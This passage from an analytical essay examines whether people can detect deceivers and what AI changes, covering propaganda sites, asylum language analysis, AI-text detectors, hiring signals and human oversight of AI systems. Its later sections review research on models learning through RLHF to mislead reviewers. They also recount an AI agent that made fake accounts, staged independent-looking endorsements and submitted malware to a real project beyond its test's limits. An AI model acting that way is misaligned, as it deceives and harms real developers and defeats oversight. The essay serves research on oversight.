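In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics.

The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten picked at random from each period. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With so few articles, a few unusually convincing ones could have hidden a modest difference.

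The experiment shows that AI rewriting let the operators publish more while keeping the credibility they had previously got by stealing articles. It doesn't prove that AI helps Russians pass as Americans, because the earlier articles had no Russian-sounding English for AI to remove. American writers and RT's English-language staff had written them.

AI did remove another sign, the copied wording. Before DC Weekly began using AI, a suspicious reader could paste one of its sentences into a search engine and find the original article. Afterwards, the same search found nothing. The researchers could still match many articles to their sources because the facts, quotations, images and publication dates were the same, but that takes much more work than searching for a sentence.

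The new method also left signs that any reader could recognize. On the first day, one article appeared online with a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes about the tone the operators had requested, such as a critical tone toward American support for the war. An editor would have deleted these notes, but an operation that publishes so many articles has little time to read them. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site as part of the Russian campaign. Similar sites that claimed to represent other American cities appeared within months.

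### What tied other propaganda to its makers

Anthropic's 2026 account describes several operations that tried to look local or independent. The table gives the evidence that led investigators to each one or linked it to the people behind it.

| Operation | How it tried to look local or independent | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker had Claude write scripts and posts that read like a local journalist's | A tip from researchers who study Wagner, the Russian mercenary group that founded the station |
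| About 70 fake news sites | Nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented reporters | Shared web hosting, and almost identical articles that appeared within three minutes of one another |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens | Users who named their employers and locations to Claude, and official branding on documents |
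| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets that sounded spontaneous | A tip from OpenAI |

None of these accounts credits a reader who noticed a foreign turn of phrase. In three of the four cases, the evidence came from other investigators or from how the operators had set up their websites. The Iranians gave themselves away by describing their jobs to the chatbot. They had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguises internet traffic, but they seem to have treated the chat as private.

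Anthropic sees little of what readers notice, because it can observe an operation while someone is planning it and writing the material, but not once the posts are online. If a Congolese reader laughed at a fake newspaper's French, that wouldn't appear in the company's records. Most of the material also reached few real people, so few had the chance to become suspicious. The radio station was an exception, since it broadcast every day. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so the table can't show how propaganda is usually exposed.

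The operator behind the radio scripts told Claude to leave out formatting that looked typical of AI, and other groups kept lists of words Claude was not to use. They apparently thought it was now riskier for readers to notice signs of AI than signs of a foreign writer.

Some propagandists had no foreign origin to conceal. The Kenyan posts appear to have been the work of a Kenyan. One person in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce false stories in Bengali for rural supporters of a political party, and asked for language simple enough for villagers to understand. Cultural or linguistic tells would not have helped these readers, because the stories were false but their writer was from the same country.

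Another operation impersonated an Iranian activist. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts on the messaging app Telegram, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts under his name. To Anthropic's knowledge, these contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

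Impersonating the activist to the activist's own contacts is far harder than posing as a stranger, because the contacts had reason to know how the activist wrote. The case shows that someone thought the imitation was good enough to use, but not how good it was. Contacts who had doubts could have stopped replying or asked the activist about it in person, and Anthropic would have learned little from either.

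The network also left a sign of its affiliation that was unrelated to AI or fluency. Iranian protesters in 2022 chanted "Woman, Life, Freedom", but the network used the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", while its first Instagram posts carefully avoided naming the group. The Persian is correct, so a grammar tool would not change it, but a reader who follows Iranian politics could recognise the slogan as the MEK's. To hide this link, the operators would have had to give up part of the message they wanted to spread.

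## Honest people with the same marks in asylum, hiring and peer review

Companies that investigate fraud publish reports about deceivers and seldom learn about the honest people who write or speak the same way. Most people with a foreign accent or clumsy English aren't hiding anything, so a screener who treats either as a warning will wrongly suspect many of them. AI that removes these marks could spare them that suspicion, but it could also leave the screener with less information for choosing between applicants.

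### Language analysis in asylum cases

An asylum seeker without a passport may have to prove where she comes from by how she speaks. Since the mid-1990s, immigration authorities in about a dozen countries, including Australia, Germany, Sweden and the UK, have used language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO). An official records an interview with the applicant. An analyst then examines her accent, grammar, vocabulary and loanwords and reports whether they fit the origin she claims. The Dutch immigration service orders an analysis only if an applicant has no valid identity documents and it already has reason to doubt her claim.

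Using the result to decide someone's nationality assumes a link between nationality and speech that linguists consider too simple. People learn to speak from the families and communities they grow up in, and those communities can cross borders. A Somali woman who grew up in a refugee camp in Kenya may use Kenyan words and pronunciations, yet still be a Somali citizen who would be in danger in Somalia. Even if the analyst describes her speech correctly, the official who reads the report could wrongly conclude that she lied.

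The interview can also mislead, because people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. An applicant may avoid her home dialect if her interpreter is from another region.

Experts disagree about who should do the analysis. Some agencies use native speakers supervised by a linguist, while others use linguists who specialise in the language. Critics argue that native speakers without training in linguistics can't reliably judge where someone comes from, but the Syrian listeners tested by Hoskin and Foulkes did very well. Even an analyst who recognised 95% of genuine applicants would reject one in twenty of them. The error rate in real cases is hard to establish because the authorities often never find out for certain where an applicant came from.

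In 2004, an international group of linguists published guidelines for governments that use LADO. They advised analysts to judge where a speaker had learned to speak and to leave decisions about nationality to officials. They wanted qualified linguists to do the work, since speaking a language natively is a different expertise from analysing it. They also wanted analysts to state how certain they were and to be free to say that a recording supported no conclusion.

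British courts have differed over how far to trust the reports. In 2010, an immigration tribunal favoured giving considerable weight to reports by native speakers supervised by a linguist. A Scottish court held in 2013 that judges must assess the reports by the ordinary rules for expert evidence, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal in 2014.

A writing tool can't help anyone in a recorded conversation, and accent conversion would help only if the applicant spoke through her own phone or computer. If accent conversion did become a problem, it would hurt honest applicants too, because dialect may be the best evidence a person who fled without papers has that she is telling the truth.

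### Whether accented statements seem less true

An asylum seeker's accent is relevant to a claim about origin, but some experiments suggest that an accent also makes people doubt statements unrelated to the speaker. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) reviews this research and adds a new experiment.

In the best-known study, from 2010, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar played native English speakers 45 statements that few people would know to be true or false, such as "Ants don't sleep". The recordings came from three native speakers, three people with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one. Listeners marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimetre line, and rated the accented statements as less true.

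The researchers had told the listeners that the speakers were only reciting statements supplied by a native speaker. They therefore ruled out prejudice and concluded that people find a statement less believable when it takes more effort to understand. Earlier research had found that people also rated written statements as truer when the colours of the text and background made them easier to read.

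In 2021, Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari got the same result with Polish-accented English. The difference shrank when listeners had heard the accent beforehand, as would be expected if difficulty understanding the accent causes it.

Other attempts to find this effect failed. Souza and Markman reused the original statements with Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no difference in credibility. Adding noise to recordings, which should also have made them harder to follow, did not change how true people thought the statements were. A Swiss study with Italian, English, French and Swiss-German accents found no effect either.

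Lorenzoni and colleagues recorded 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries. Sixty Italians each heard only one of the two groups and rated how true the statements were on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.58 from native speakers and 3.50 from foreign speakers, a difference small enough to be chance. Hearing a statement a second time raised its rating by about 0.6 in both groups. Other Italians rated the foreign voices as less honest and less competent, but these impressions did not explain the truth ratings.

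With about 30 listeners in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the failed replications make it unlikely that an accent reliably reduces belief in any statement.

Results with trivia may not predict what happens when people speak for themselves. In *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, Israeli native Hebrew speakers heard a proposal from a Palestinian delegate. When his Hebrew had a heavy Arabic accent, they thought him less competent and less warm and judged his proposal less favourable to them. The lie-detection experiments also tended to find that judges disbelieved non-native speakers.

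The results from Israel contradicted a possibility the researchers had considered, that a Palestinian with no detectable accent would seem odd and therefore less convincing. Software that removes an honest speaker's accent might therefore help him even if listeners know he is foreign, though they might react differently if they knew about the software.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

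Honest writers can now be suspected of using AI. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89. For 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average was about 5%.

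Many detectors of that period relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word in a text. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of people with a small English vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the share flagged as AI-written fell to 12%. An honest foreign student could therefore have avoided a false accusation by having AI revise the wording. Simplifying the American essays raised the share of them flagged to 57%.

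The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so the gap between 61% and 5% may not be due entirely to language. But the rewriting experiment compared each essay with another version of itself, and its results support the explanation that limited vocabulary caused many of the false alarms.

AI detectors now vary enormously in how often they flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. One flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Professional human editing lowered one detector's false positives from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. These figures show that some detectors are unreliable, but not whether they are biased against non-native speakers, because the study included no manuscripts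 by native speakers. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

Commercial detectors seem to have improved. Turnitin, which sells one, responded to the 2023 study by reporting that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) provide more independent evidence in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They used the detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have influenced them, and they found no sign of more false positives among international applicants.

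AI detectors may flag a non-native writer who uses AI to improve her English. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to improve the prose of 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015. The detectors GPTZero and Pangram had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the new versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The request allowed extensive rewriting, so a tool that only corrected grammar would probably have led to fewer flags.

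The detectors correctly flagged these abstracts as changed by AI. But the research and ideas were still the authors' own, and a university that treated every flag as proof of cheating would accuse people who had only wanted better English.

### How admissions officers treated AI essays

Isley and colleagues' data on 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 also showed what happened to applicants who used AI. By the last year, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones had submitted at least one essay that AI had probably written, although the programme banned this and made applicants sign a statement that they had complied.

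Essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. The largest gains were in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other facts about the applicants. Among essays of similar quality, the difference was 2.6 points. The better writing seems to have only partly offset the penalty. Applicants who used AI may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

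The admissions office did not run essays through a detector, so any penalty had to come from readers' impressions. In an experiment, five admissions officers rated essays, about half of them AI-written, for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. When officers leaned towards "AI", GPTZero also classified the essay as AI-written 68% of the time, which gives their suspicion a likelihood ratio of about 2.

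They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had actually written them. An honest applicant whose style reminds a reader of ChatGPT could lose marks in the same way.

Applicants who broke the ban had made a false statement about who wrote their essays, so penalizing them isn't necessarily unfair. But the penalty does limit what international applicants gain from AI, because readers who used to mark them down for awkward English may now do so when their English seems too smooth.

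### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Admissions officers also have transcripts, test scores and references. An employer hiring a stranger for a small online job has much less information, so the written application matters more. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers from around the world send a short proposal and a price. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

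The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and submitting a proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. They had a language model score the proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal. The other four were general qualities, including mostly correct English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

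| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got higher scores, and they were more likely to do the job well. Employers couldn't see the effort, but they could see the tailoring and were willing to pay for it. This is how a signal should work in Spence's model.

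In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Effort still predicted five-star work nearly as well as before, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text. Scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who would do a good job.

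Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for getting less able workers, so workers bore most of the loss. These figures come from a model that estimates ability from workers' prices and effort. Real employers could respond by setting a short test or talking to applicants.

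Good English seems to have mattered little in this market. Before ChatGPT, employers showed no clear willingness to pay for the four general qualities, which included grammar, but they did pay for signs that the worker had read the post. AI therefore removed a useful sign of effort, while honest workers with imperfect English may have faced little prejudice in the first place.

### Polished prose in scientific papers

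Scientists who aren't native English speakers have more to gain, because most leading journals publish in English. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without formal publication. The preprints came from the repositories arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). The researchers estimated from each abstract's wording whether AI had helped to write it.

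After authors first appeared to use AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase was 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two repositories. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. Names and workplaces are a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI helps most where writing in English used to take the most time.

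Kusumegi and colleagues also measured how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who took sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research would have been somewhat right, but only about the papers without signs of AI.

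A clear, simple sentence scores low on complexity, so the score doesn't measure good English. The results therefore don't show that correct grammar ever indicated good research, or that it has stopped doing so. The study also doesn't establish that AI caused the reversal. Authors with weak results may be the ones who let AI write the most elaborate prose. Reviewers may also recognise AI writing and mark it down, as the admissions officers seem to have done, in which case their verdicts don't measure the research independently of the writing.

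### What outsiders gain and screeners lose

None of these studies counts how many honest people avoided rejection because AI improved their English. International applicants wrote better essays and Asian scientists posted more papers, but these gains don't show that readers treated them more fairly, and the admissions data give some reason to doubt it.

The screeners' loss is better documented, and it also hurts outsiders. An employer who can't learn anything from proposals will rely more on price and reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that journal editors will turn to authors' past records and university names. A talented newcomer from an unknown university would then get past the language barrier, but readers would no longer pay attention to what she wrote.

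The effect depends on how much AI the applicant uses. If a programmer uses it only to correct his grammar, his proposal can still show that he read the job post. The employer loses little information, and the programmer isn't marked down for errors irrelevant to the job. If AI writes the whole proposal, it also does the tailoring, which then no longer shows that he read the post. Correcting grammar also removes more useful information when the job requires good English, because the mistakes were evidence of ability.

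All of this concerns ability and effort. Spence's reasoning also applies to deceit, but we can't assume the loss is the same size, because deceivers are not necessarily weak or lazy applicants. Before ChatGPT existed, a skilled North Korean programmer using a false name already had good reason to write a careful, tailored proposal, and an employer who chose the most tailored proposals might well have hired him.

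Employers also find out fairly soon whether a worker is any good, and Freelancer.com records their ratings. But employers may never learn that a competent worker was an impostor, so nobody can make the same before-and-after comparison for deceit. The harm to honest people is easier to infer, because a recruiter who rejects every clumsy letter turns away the same honest applicants whether he is worried about laziness or fraud.

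## Human judges overseeing AI systems

Recruiters, editors and asylum officials judge people. Other reviewers have to judge an AI system, or work that an AI system may have done, and stop anything harmful before it goes further. They work in three main arrangements:

- A reviewer approves work from people who may have used AI. A volunteer who maintains a free program, for instance, decides whether to accept a stranger's changes to it.
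- A reviewer approves what an AI system has produced, such as a suggested diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants.
- A judge reads an argument between two AI systems that defend opposite answers, and picks the winner. Researchers call this debate, and they propose it for questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone.

All three arrangements can rest on the assumption that a competent person will sense when something is off, just as a bank customer counts on spotting a clumsy scam email. None of them strictly needs this assumption, since a maintainer can run code before accepting it and debaters are supposed to point out each other's mistakes. But a reviewer with two hundred decisions to make in a day may have little to rely on except their sense that something is off.

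### What EU law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that sort job applications or help to assess asylum claims. Developers must build these systems so that the overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

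The Act originally scheduled these duties to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't depend on the overseer catching errors by reading the output. A developer could help her find anomalies by showing her the records behind each recommendation. But the duty to stay aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own. A warning about the bias could make her reject more recommendations, good and bad alike, much as warnings about deception made the judges in Levine's experiments more suspicious but no more accurate.

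The Act has a stricter requirement for one kind of system, those that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This gives the reviewers something specific to check, though they still have to look at the right evidence.

### Training on approval

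A human impostor gives away his origin because he grew up somewhere else and learned to speak there. An AI system has no first language showing through its English. It may write poor Bavarian, but a later model may write it well. When a doctor reads a diagnosis from an AI system, she already knows that AI wrote it, so recognising AI writing doesn't help her. She needs some sign when the diagnosis is wrong.

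Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models, can remove such signs. People rate or compare a model's answers, though they can only penalise the mistakes they notice, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters approve of.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and a reviewer notices half of the wrong answers. Training discourages those 15. The model might learn to answer those 15 questions correctly, which leaves 15 wrong answers, or it might learn only to make the 15 answers look right, which leaves all 30 wrong. In either case the reviewer notices no errors and approves all 100 answers, so she can't tell from her approvals whether the model has improved.

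In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers to questions about long stories and its solutions to programming problems, with limited time for each. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of the model's answers, but they were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The model had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and some of its faulty programs passed the tests that reviewers thought to run.

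The models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time would have caught more. The result shows what approval can reward, but not how often today's models mislead the people who check them. It also doesn't show that the models were lying, if a lie has to contradict what its author believes. If a model never represented its answer as false, the reviewer is just as badly off, and looking for cues to lying would not help, because there is no lie.

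### Advice from a single AI system

An AI system can also try to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who had a financial incentive to persuade them. Quiz takers followed the model's advice more often than the person's, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

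In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), Danry and colleagues showed people news headlines with an AI system's verdict on whether each was true. A false verdict misled people more with a deceptive explanation than without one. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. However, logically invalid explanations convinced people less, so some readers were evaluating the argument and not only its tone.

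Mistakes in logic can help a reviewer catch a deceiver. But an argument from an invented fact can be logically valid, and then the reviewer has to look outside the text to discover that the fact was invented.

### Judging a debate

Debate is meant to help the judge detect deception by having AI systems challenge each other's claims. If one system invents a fact, its opponent has a reason to expose it. The judge can follow the objections and decide whether the answers are good enough, so she doesn't have to notice anything suspicious herself. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

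The results of debate experiments so far depend heavily on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help judges answer questions about a story when the debaters lacked full access to information. Debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters had the text and the judge didn't. Without this difference in information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

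In one of the successful experiments, by Khan and colleagues in 2024, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues. One difference is that each persuasive debater faced an equally persuasive opponent. Another is that the software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the story, which gave the judges a small independent record to check claims against. The experiment therefore can't show how well they would have done on argument alone.

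Carro and colleagues tested human judges without giving the debaters any hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers collected 507 judgments across the human experiments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject.

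| What the human judges got | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Advice from a single AI expert | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The increases after a debate and after a weighted vote were statistically significant, but the other two changes could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path to human oversight.

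The figures are less encouraging than the size of the first rise suggests. The judges started almost nine points below 50%, so they would have gained that much if the debate had only made them drop their first answer and guess at random. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with a group that size the true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. At 57.6% accuracy, the false side still won more than two debates in five.

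The comparison with a single expert is also weaker than it looks. The judges in that group started ten points higher, so they had less room to improve. The expert defended the false statement as often as the true one, so the group would have scored 50% if everyone had followed it. The result is therefore consistent with both judges who ignored the expert and judges who believed everything it told them.

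Voting did better than a single judge, but discussion could lead judges to abandon correct answers. On panels of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right felt more confident. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. Giving each side of a debate equal time doesn't protect a judge from being swayed by a majority of fellow judges.

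### An AI agent and its fake supporters

In July 2026, a student had to hold out against the apparent agreement of everyone who disagreed with him, all of them played by an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off some of their safeguards. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the instructions also mistakenly told Anthropic's model Mythos 5 that the intended solution was off limits.

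Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website for sharing and discussing code, and wrongly concluded that a free program called myNetwork offered a way into the test network. Using the name miraholt31, it submitted an update to myNetwork that contained hidden malware. The program's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, had to decide whether to accept the update.

AISI's *Incident Report* credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code. Reuters (2026) gives a fuller account, in which Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, caught it first. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to when he came across the update and posted a public warning that it hid malware.

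Miraholt31 replied that the update was harmless. A second account, using the name Lena Brandt and supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, then said that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The model had planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026). Miraholt31 then thanked the other account for its "independent verification".

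Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code. He also ran it in an isolated environment on his own machine, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported his accusation. The maintainer later closed the update "for security reasons" and confirmed that it was malicious.

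Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so it isn't known what he or she noticed before rejecting the update. The rejection came after Demir's warning. The maintainer may have found the malware independently, or may have been ready to accept the update until a stranger objected. The case is therefore poor evidence that a maintainer will sense a deception, although AISI's short version makes it sound as if that safeguard worked.

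Demir noticed the malware but didn't realize that an AI was behind the accounts. He told Reuters he took them for a human hacker because they were lying to him, and he didn't think an AI would lie to real developers. That assumption misled him about who he was dealing with, but it didn't impair his judgment of the code. As with accents, identifying the source was a separate question from detecting the deception, and only the judgment of the code mattered to people who used myNetwork.

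According to TechSpot, the agent also signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. A human attacker might have faked this sign of belonging with a phrasebook, but the agent could have continued the conversation in Danish.

Human attackers had already used fake supporters. In the attack on the compression program XZ Utils, which came to light in 2024, someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work. Other accounts, apparently fake, complained that the exhausted maintainer was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, became suspicious when he measured that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should have, and he discovered the attack by reading the code.

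AISI also discovered its own agent's activity from a record, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

### Checks that don't depend on noticing

People mostly discover lies through evidence and other people, so an oversight scheme can make it routine to check evidence and consult others, even when nothing seems wrong.

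The most direct check compares a claim with a record that the deceiver doesn't control. Demir did this by running the code. An overseer can look up a quotation, recalculate a total or ask the hospital whether a patient had the test that an AI summary mentions. The hospital's answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the summary was. But a check protects only against the problems it covers. The reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tested the programs, and the faulty ones passed. Checking can also be risky. According to Willison's diagram from the AISI report, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment in which someone tested its malware.

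The record also has to be independent. As an invented example, suppose a competent reviewer approves 90% of safe updates and 20% of malicious ones. Her approval is 4.5 times as likely for a safe update as for a malicious one. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, approval from both is about 20 times as likely for a safe update. A fake account approves whatever its owner submits, so its approval should be ignored. Lena Brandt's review provided no evidence, but it had made Demir doubt a correct conclusion.

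AI also makes it easier to build a record of past work. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent called Kai Gritun that submitted correct fixes to popular projects in early 2026 and quickly built a reputation that would have taken a person months. The maintainers were right to accept those fixes, but they might review the agent's later submissions less carefully. In Spence's terms, a reputation was a signal because it took so long to earn, and Jia Tan had to work for two years to earn one.

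Calling back on a known channel confirms who sent a message. A clerk who gets an urgent payment request from her manager can ring the manager on the number she already has. This works however well an AI system imitates the manager's writing or voice, as long as the fraudster hasn't taken over the phone. It doesn't work for a newcomer. The maintainer of myNetwork had no number for Lena Brandt, and any number on her profile would have belonged to the agent. A callback is also of little use where identity isn't in doubt, such as when a doctor needs to know whether an AI system's diagnosis is right.

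Asking for checkable details works on human liars because a false answer could expose them. An AI system can easily produce a hotel's name and a follow-up story, and it doesn't face prosecution.

Even a truthful answer may not help. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated websites so that nobody could be harmed. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions.

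After about four such additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models they tested also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would hurt real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected a test.

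*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. If an overseer had stopped the model and asked whether the attack was acceptable, it would often have answered correctly, and she would have found no signs of lying because it wasn't lying. But the answer didn't predict what the model would do next, so a log of its actions was better evidence than an interview.

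Questions are more useful when the overseer can test the answer. If an AI system reports that a program is safe, she can ask for the exact line that handles a password and look at it. Like a record, that answer gives her evidence to check, but both are useful only if she knows enough to check them.

### AI systems as lie detectors

People have limited time, so another AI system could do the judging instead. The EU AI Act already anticipates something like this. It classifies AI lie detectors used by police or migration authorities as high-risk, which means a human must still oversee them.

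In a 2024 study reviewed by Markowitz and Levine, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost every statement to be true, even when the researchers' instructions encouraged suspicion. Telling the models what share of the statements were lies didn't remove this truth bias. A later study found that one of Google's Gemini models leaned towards "true" for people's opinions of their friends but strongly towards "lie" for videos of students questioned about cheating.

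In Markowitz and Levine's own experiment, how often the models called statements true depended on the theory of deception that guided them, which suggests that describing AI judges as gullible is too simple. About half of the statements were lies, so the judges that called 88.1% of statements true, the highest rate, could catch at most about 24% of the lies. Those with the lowest rate, 32.2%, must have rejected at least about 36% of the true statements. On interviews about cheating, accuracy ranged from 30% to 73% depending on the theory, so some of these judges would have been more accurate if every verdict had been reversed.

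In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a few examples labelled truthful or deceptive and asked it to classify new ones. It was right about 80% of the time on statements from court trials and 74.5% on hotel reviews, but only 56% on people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked.

The trial figure is a doubtful measure of lie detection. It comes from only 121 video clips, and statements were labelled according to the trial's outcome, so an innocent person who was convicted would count as a liar. The recordings were also public, so GPT-4o may have learned about some of the cases in training. The false hotel reviews came from people paid to invent them, while the true ones came from travel websites. A much smaller program trained on the same collection scored 88%, which suggests that the text from the two sources differed in ways that were easy to learn.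 Velutharambath and colleagues found that such differences often don't carry over to new lies. The descriptions of people are the fairest of the three tests because the same speakers told both truths and lies. On that test, GPT-4o did little better than Bond and DePaulo's human judges.

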